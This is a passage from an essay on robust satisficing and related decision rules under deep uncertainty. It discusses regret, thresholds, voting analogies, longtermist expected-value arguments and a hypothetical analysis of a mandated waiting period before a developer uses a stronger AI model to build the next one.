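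A limit on regret has an advantage over a fixed threshold when no policy can meet the threshold. If the threshold is 2°C of warming, and under some assumptions one policy leads to 2.5°C and another to 5°C, both fail, so those assumptions don't affect the choice. A limit on regret would distinguish between the two policies.

### Regret in a recent climate study

Climate researchers still use regret. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, assembled 100 versions of the models that economists use to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. They calculated the best emissions path under each version, tested every path under all 100, and selected the one whose largest regret was smallest. That path reaches full decarbonisation in 2050, nearly thirty years before the path that maximises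 expected welfare with equal weight on every version. In these models, emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon more than the ideal total produces, on average, four times the regret of emitting the same amount less.

This study uses minimax regret, which ranks policies by their largest regret and involves neither a threshold nor a count. RAND's book describes its criterion as drawing on minimax regret but "not identical to" it, and the two can select different policies. The largest regrets of A, B and C are 100, 40 and 90, so minimax regret selects B, whereas counting the functions with regret of at most 20 selects C. Rennels and colleagues also tried minimising average regret and again got full decarbonisation in 2050, though with a slower move to negative emissions afterwards.

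Minimax regret also violates condition α, but spoilers are less of a risk in this study than in the example. The benchmark under each version of the model is the best path an optimisation could find, so adding another path of the same kind should not raise it, although adding a new kind of policy, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, could. Mogensen and Thorstad's objection to regret is therefore strongest where analysts compare a few hand-picked policies, as Robalino and Lempert did.

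### Difficulties with a fixed threshold

Some DMDU researchers already use fixed thresholds. In *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020) examined an invented town that releases pollution into a lake. Above a critical concentration, the lake shifts to a polluted state from which it cannot recover unless people intervene. For each of four objectives, they scored each policy by the share of 10,000 scenarios in which it met a set level. They call this measure the "domain criterion", although Starr's rule counts the scenarios in which a policy is best. For pollution, they used the critical concentration, which has a physical basis. They took the levels for the other objectives, including the town's economic benefit, from earlier research where they could.

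A threshold without a physical basis is harder to defend, and the choice of policy can depend on it. In the example, B scores 1.00 at any threshold up to 60 and zero above that. C wins at every threshold between 60 and 100, and at 65 it scores 0.39 against 0.35 for A. The rule therefore cannot pick a policy for a decision-maker who can say only that "good enough" lies somewhere between 55 and 65. It also cannot separate B from C at a very low threshold such as 10, because both pass everywhere.

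The count also ignores how badly a policy fails, as the switch from B to C shows. At a threshold of 65, B misses by 5 whatever the value of p, while C misses by as much as 55. Averaged evenly over the range, the shortfall is 5 for B, about 17 for C and about 21 for A, yet B ranks last. This is a serious defect when the aim is to avoid catastrophe, because a policy that fails narrowly in 100 of 1,000 futures would rank below one that fails disastrously in 99.

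*From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) examines a rule that does consider the size of the shortfall, and which is also called "robust satisficing". It concerns a seller who has a revenue target τ and a reference distribution P₀ for what buyers will pay, based for example on past data. The seller looks for the pricing scheme with the smallest k for which

expected revenue under P ≥ τ − k × d(P, P₀)

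holds for every distribution P under consideration, where d is the distance between two distributions. A small k means that revenue cannot fall far below the target unless the truth is far from the reference. But the rule, like its info-gap namesake, needs a reference to start from, and under deep uncertainty the evidence may not supply one.

Another problem is that exceeding the threshold does not raise a policy's score. Suppose a new policy yields 65 in both states. It is better than B in each, but at a threshold of 50 both policies score 1.00, so the rule permits either. B is then a dominated option, meaning that some alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Slote's view also permits dominated options, which many philosophers consider a reason to reject it.

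Mogensen and Thorstad answer that robust satisficing can be necessary for rational choice without being sufficient. The decision-maker first finds the policies with the highest score and then chooses among them on other grounds, for example by discarding dominated ones. Discarding them deals with B and, unlike breaking ties by regret, does not bring spoilers back, because a policy can be discarded only in favour of one that is at least as good in every state.

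The answer leaves more of the decision to these other grounds than it may seem to. A policy that yields 55 in the good state and 90 in the bad one also scores 1.00, and neither it nor B dominates the other. This policy has a higher expected value than B whenever p is above one in seven, but the rule does not rank one above the other.

The choice of robustness measure also matters in applied work. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) set out the conditions under which different measures rank options the same way or differently, and tested them on cases from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands.

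### Voting rules without a threshold

Mogensen and Thorstad think a different problem is the strongest obstacle to justifying the rule. They have compared approval voting only with plurality voting. Some other voting methods need no threshold, and one of those may be better than both.

One candidate rule is to compare policies in pairs and choose the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of its rivals. Brams and Fishburn claim that approval voting elects such options more often than plurality voting does. In the example, B is the Condorcet winner because its expected value is higher than A's on 60 percent of the range and higher than C's on 56 percent. The rule would select B without anyone having to say what is good enough, and adding C2 or D would not change the result.

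There may be no Condorcet winner, however. Suppose there are three possible states, in which policy X yields 30, 10 and 20, policy Y yields 20, 30 and 10, and policy Z yields 10, 20 and 30. If all probability distributions over the states get equal weight, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each on five ninths of the distributions. Whichever policy a rule selects from the three, one of the others beats it, and a rule that follows the majority between two options must select that other policy once the third is removed. Any such rule therefore violates condition α here, which is the fault that led Mogensen and Thorstad to reject the domain criterion.

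One could also add up each policy's expected values across all the functions. This satisfies condition α and needs no threshold, but it ranks policies the same way as expected value at p = 0.5, so it brings back the single probability that DMDU researchers set out to avoid.

A more serious alternative fixes the share of functions and compares the levels that policies reach. For example, an analyst might compare the highest expected value that each policy attains on at least 90 percent of the range. This is 10 for A, 60 for B and 19 for C, so B wins. Each policy's score is independent of the other policies, so the rule satisfies condition α, and a policy that narrowly misses some level loses only a little. The analyst has to choose the share instead of the level, but in this example the choice is easier to defend, because B wins for any share above 44 percent.

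## Deciding whether to use the rule for long-term and AI policy

A council that has settled on a measure and a threshold can use robust satisficing as a criterion of rightness, a standard for which choices are correct, or as a decision procedure, a method for choosing. The distinction is familiar from debates about utilitarianism. Someone who believes that the right act is always the one with the best consequences may still advise people to keep their promises without calculating, because people who calculate make mistakes and lose one another's trust.

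Robust satisficing needs different support as a criterion of rightness than as a decision procedure. Mogensen and Thorstad find it natural to think that a criterion of rightness holds necessarily if it holds at all, so argument alone can establish or refute it. A procedure is reliable only for particular people in particular circumstances, and we have to learn from experience which ones. Spoilers and dominated options are serious objections to a criterion but matter less for a procedure, because a rule that gives odd results in invented examples may still lead to good policies most of the time.

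### Evidence that the rule works

RDM's developers sometimes write as if they are offering a procedure. Lempert and his co-authors acknowledged in 2006 that the claim that RDM improves decisions "must be empirically tested". Mogensen and Thorstad answer that nobody can yet run the test that matters for long-term policy. RDM is only a few decades old, and the results of a policy meant to work over centuries are not yet known.

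In 2019 Lempert cited evaluations of RDM's tools, including an experiment by Gong and colleagues that compared scenarios with forecasts as decision aids. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that these studies look at how decision-makers use and perceive the tools today, not at how their policies turn out in the long run. Such studies can still support some claims made for RDM. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that policy advice based on predictions can undermine trust, and that DMDU can repair the conversation between experts, decision-makers and the public. Researchers could test that within a few years by asking the people involved, but they could not learn in the same way whether the policies were good.

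Defenders of RDM might cite the poor record of conventional forecasting under deep uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that record but reply that it supports every alternative equally, including methods nobody has invented yet. A subtler defence is that psychology and experience show RDM to be the kind of method that should work. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that we know very little about which kinds of method succeed over long periods, and that if we knew more, we would not be so deeply uncertain.

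This last answer is a little hasty, because a planner can be deeply uncertain about the climate in 2200 and still have good evidence that committees overlook fewer dangers when they consider many scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad seem to have softened their view. In 2020 they wrote that "all we have to go on is whether it works in theory". In the 2022 version they still think that the rule's appeal must rest mainly on intuitions about how to choose, but they allow that indirect evidence might support it as a procedure.

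They do not say what that evidence would be. Researchers could, for example, take energy or water plans from the 1970s, apply several rules using only what planners knew then, and compare the recommendations with what happened. The comparison would cover decades instead of centuries, and researchers could check each plan against only one of the many futures that had been possible.

### DMDU methods as heuristics for institutions

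Thorstad (2025), in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, argues that DMDU methods are procedures. More exactly, they are heuristics, simplified methods that often produce good decisions at a reasonable cost. The article identifies four features that are typical of heuristics and finds them in most DMDU methods:

- **Neglect of information.** RDM analysts start from the choice at hand and construct only the futures that help them compare the options.
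- **Few inferences.** An info-gap analyst works out how large an error a policy can tolerate, but not how bad the results would be if the error were larger.
- **Search mixed with choice.** RDM analysts use each round of tests to think of new policies, which they then test in turn.
- **Attention to building the model.** DMDU researchers give detailed advice on constructing scenarios and consulting experts.

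None of these features would make sense in a criterion of rightness. The risk that a dam may burst affects whether building it is right, even if the planner overlooks that risk.

Robust satisficing, as noted earlier, counts the functions on which a policy falls short but ignores by how much. This is a serious fault if the rule is a criterion, but it may be acceptable in a heuristic if it saves effort. Ignoring the size of the shortfalls saves almost no effort here, because the computation is finished before anyone applies the rule. Thorstad's argument therefore supports RDM's methods of modelling and search better than it supports the rule for choosing a policy at the end.

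Thorstad also argues that DMDU methods suit institutions. A shopper can do well with a simple heuristic, such as buying the first ripe, unblemished apple under a certain price. A company buying an orchard has more at stake, has more staff and computing power, and needs several people to agree. It also has to learn its methods, while evolution has shaped some of the shopper's heuristics. DMDU methods require skill in modelling, usually involve consultation, and take too many resources for small decisions. Their developers designed them for problems such as the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which had to plan London's flood defences for a century although climate models could not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead.

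One part of this argument counts against robust satisficing. Thorstad observes that an individual can easily decide what is good enough, while a diverse group may struggle to agree on how much is enough, or even on which goods to consider. An institution that uses a fixed threshold must reach this agreement. It must also agree on the limit if it limits regret instead, or on the share if it compares the levels that policies reach on a fixed share of functions.

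The heuristic reading is most useful for answering people who ask why institutions should not just maximise expected utility (expected value, with outcomes measured by how good they are). Thorstad replies that even if the right act is the one with the highest expected utility, calculating expected utilities may be a poor way to find it. A parent who acts out of love will sometimes favour a child too much, but would probably do worse by calculating, because that would make the family cold and distrustful. Under deep uncertainty, a probabilistic model good enough to match DMDU methods would take enormous resources to build, and Thorstad reports that reputable consultants often refuse to build one. Their refusal is evidence that the usual method is unreliable in these cases, but it does not show that RDM is reliable. We discuss RDM's missing track record later.

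### Errors in simplified models

Thorstad's other reason is that a simpler method can be more accurate when data are sparse, because a complex model may fit chance patterns in the data. A similar argument applies to choosing a policy. Analysts build a much simpler model than they would if they had unlimited time to account for everything they know, so the policy that looks best in their model may do so only because of the simplifications.

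Suppose ten speculative policies are each actually worth 50, and the model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20. An eleventh policy is worth 60, and the model estimates it exactly. An analyst who picks the highest estimate will choose one of the speculative policies about 97 percent of the time, even though the eleventh is better. A rule that favours policies that are good enough on many versions of the model would tend to choose the eleventh, which does equally well on all of them.

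But if the versions' errors were independent, averaging their estimates would also favour it. So the argument is a good reason to use many models, as RDM analysts do, but a weaker reason to judge a policy by how many models it is satisfactory on. The argument also fails if every version shares the same mistake.

A policy that is satisfactory in every future the analysts imagined may also be more likely to survive futures they did not imagine. Engineers similarly build bridges to hold several times the expected load, partly to protect against unforeseen causes of failure. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument without endorsing it. The analogy may fail, because a bridge's spare strength helps against many kinds of load, while a policy that is robust to every imagined economic shock may offer no protection against a new disease.

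### Longtermism and expected value

Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, roughly defines longtermism as the thesis that in a wide range of decisions, the best option overall is the one with the best effects on the far future. The usual argument for it relies on expected value. The future may contain so many people that even a small change in its prospects outweighs anything we could do for people now. If expected value is the wrong guide under deep uncertainty, this argument might fail.

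In *How to think about an uncertain future*, Sam Hilton criticises how longtermists use expected value. The piece addresses the effective altruism movement, a community that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Hilton allows that the highest expected value may be the right aim, but argues that calculating it is often the wrong tool because the results look more precise than they are and distract people from risks they have not identified. Hilton says that after the 2008 financial crisis, risk managers in finance largely stopped estimating likelihoods and now ask how bad each risk would be and how vulnerable the firm is to it. They also describe the worst case before and after any precautions.

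Hilton thinks longtermists who used such tools might favour broader efforts to shape the future over work on specific risks, and would plan to change course as they learned more. But Hilton doubts this would greatly weaken the case for caring about the long term, since most methods for managing uncertainty encourage preventing extreme risks. The fact that firms adopted a method is some evidence that it works, but does not prove it, least of all over centuries.

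In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) argue that their conclusion holds under several departures from standard expected value theory. Risk aversion strengthens it, they say, because the policies they favour reduce the risk of catastrophe. Imprecise probabilities would threaten their case if a reasonable representor (the set of probability functions representing someone's uncertainty) included a function on which spending on AI safety saved fewer lives than distributing bed nets against malaria. They describe one such function, which gives an expected 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001 percent chance of catastrophe from AI, and a 0.001 percent relative reduction in that chance for every $1 billion spent. On these figures, $100 saves only 0.001 lives in expectation. They do not think any reasonable representor includes this function, but they are more confident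 that it would be unreasonable as someone's single best estimate.

They reply that ambiguity aversion, a preference for gambles with known probabilities, is irrational. They also argue that an altruist who has this preference should care about ambiguity in how the world will go, rather than in how much difference their own action makes. Humanity's chance of extinction is already very ambiguous, and they see no reason to think that preparing for pandemics makes it more ambiguous.

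These replies do not cover robust satisficing. Someone who is averse to ambiguity may still compare policies by their expected values, adjusted for the ambiguity, so an enormous benefit can still determine which policy they choose. Under robust satisficing, value above the threshold may add nothing to a policy's score. This difference matters most if Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which they regard as one of the most plausible ways for it to fail. Their example is a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people who could have been saved will die.

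### The rule and a long shot

The following example goes beyond Mogensen and Thorstad's paper, which does not apply their rule to gambles with a tiny chance of a huge benefit. Suppose an analyst's best guess is that a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a benefit of 10¹² and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected value is a million. A safe policy produces 150 for certain, and the threshold is 100.

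The long shot is satisfactory on every probability function that gives it more than a one-in-ten-billion chance of success, but if the analyst counts states instead of probability functions, it is satisfactory only in those where it succeeds.

| What the analyst counts | Long shot | Safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a chance of success from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with a chance from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁶, with equal weight on each power of ten | 0.50 | 1.00 |
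| 1,000 simulated futures, in one of which the long shot succeeds | 0.001 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the rule permits either policy, and the long shot wins easily if the decision-maker breaks the tie by expected value. In the other two rows, the rule selects the safe policy. The rule therefore restrains long shots when it counts states, but may not when it counts functions, the version Mogensen and Thorstad find easier to defend. Even the count of states depends on how the analyst divides them. With only two states, success and failure, the long shot would be satisfactory in half of them.

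The threshold also matters, because a demanding one can lead the rule to recommend a gamble, even though the rule sounds cautious. If the threshold rises to 200, the safe policy is never satisfactory and the rule selects the long shot in all three rows, even the last, where the long shot succeeds in only one future in a thousand.

Whether the representor includes chances below 10⁻¹⁰ is partly an empirical question. Thorstad argues that the probability of a long-term effect often falls faster than the size of the effect grows. If an action's effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives, the chance of an effect worth more than fifty lives is below one in a million. The chance of a benefit of 10¹² would be far below 10⁻¹⁰. Historical studies give Thorstad's claim some support, for example by showing that the populations of Hiroshima and Nagasaki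 returned to their pre-war levels by the mid-1950s. Thorstad accepts that there are exceptions, such as tracking asteroids that could cause human extinction.

Refusing long shots also has a drawback. Greaves and MacAskill cite an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas about a series of gambles, each offering a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize than the one before. Anyone who won't follow the series to its end must at some point reject an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of an arbitrarily small drop in the chance of winning it. Counting states has this effect everywhere above the threshold. For example, if the long shot's prize rises from 10¹² to 10¹⁵, its score in the last row of the table stays at 0.001.

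Hilton suggests that such puzzles disappear once people stop using expected value calculations where they do not belong. Hilton's example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to cause infinite suffering unless you hand over your wallet. The table gives some reason to doubt this suggestion, because a rule from the DMDU literature can still favour the gamble. Greaves and MacAskill answer such puzzles by arguing that society does not face such extreme odds. They think $1 billion of careful spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. They concede that the odds are more troubling for an individual donor, whose chance of making the difference may be one in ten billion.

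### Proposals for AI governance

Mogensen and Thorstad name AI only in their opening list of threats and do not apply the rule to it. Since 2023, advocates of DMDU have proposed using RDM in AI governance. They suggest building agent-based models like the one Robalino and Lempert built for climate policy. The agents in the new models would be governments, AI companies, civil society groups and users. Analysts would vary the uncertain inputs over tens of thousands of scenarios and look for policies that do well in most of them.

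A more recent proposal is to give policy institutes a shared model of events such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Each institute would adapt the model and choose signposts, observable events that would trigger a switch to a plan prepared in advance. Sharing a model also creates a risk that the institutes will all overlook the same danger.

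These are research plans, and there seems to be no completed RDM study of AI governance. Robalino and Lempert could check their model against data from 1995, but researchers have no comparable records of catastrophic AI failures that they could use to discard bad models.

### How an analyst might assess a mandatory wait

Suppose legislators are considering a law that would make a leading AI developer wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would last 60 to 90 days, but they have not yet chosen the exact length. An analyst could use robust satisficing to compare this wait with no wait.

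Let p be the probability that the new model has a dangerous flaw its developer has missed, q the probability that testers find and fix such a flaw during the wait, and r the risk that the wait itself adds, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead. If we assume, very crudely, that every flaw left in place causes a catastrophe, the risk is

p without the wait, and p × (1 − q) + r with it.

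The wait reduces the risk only if p × q is greater than r. The evidence does not determine any of the three numbers, so the analyst must choose a range for each.

The analyst must next decide what to count. If the analyst counts simulated futures, the proportion containing a catastrophe will largely reflect how often the analyst put a flaw into the simulation. Counting combinations of p, q and r avoids this but requires a measure to weight them. If testers have the same chance of finding a flaw each day, a 50 percent chance of finding it within 60 days implies about a 65 percent chance within 90. Giving every value of q equal weight for the 60-day wait therefore gives unequal weight to its values for the 90-day wait, and the analyst has no obvious reason to choose equal weights for one wait rather than the other.

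A fixed threshold would be a maximum acceptable risk, t. Having no wait is then satisfactory wherever p is at most t, and the wait is satisfactory wherever p × (1 − q) + r is at most t. A fixed threshold prevents vote-splitting, which is a danger here because a wait of 60 to 90 days comes in 31 versions, one for each number of days. Legislators, companies and the public would still have to agree on t. If they could not, the analyst could report the level of risk that each option stays below on, say, 90 percent of the combinations, but the three groups would then have to agree on the percentage.

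If several options tied for the highest score, legislators would have to choose among them on other grounds, such as how long each would delay useful products. They would also have to decide how to weigh safety against national advantage. Mogensen and Thorstad set aside such disagreements about values.

This policy would at least produce some evidence quickly. After a few models, regulators could see how many serious flaws testers found in the first 60 days and how many more by day 90, and adjust the wait. They would learn much less about r, because they might not discover that the wait had helped a less careful developer until that developer was already ahead.
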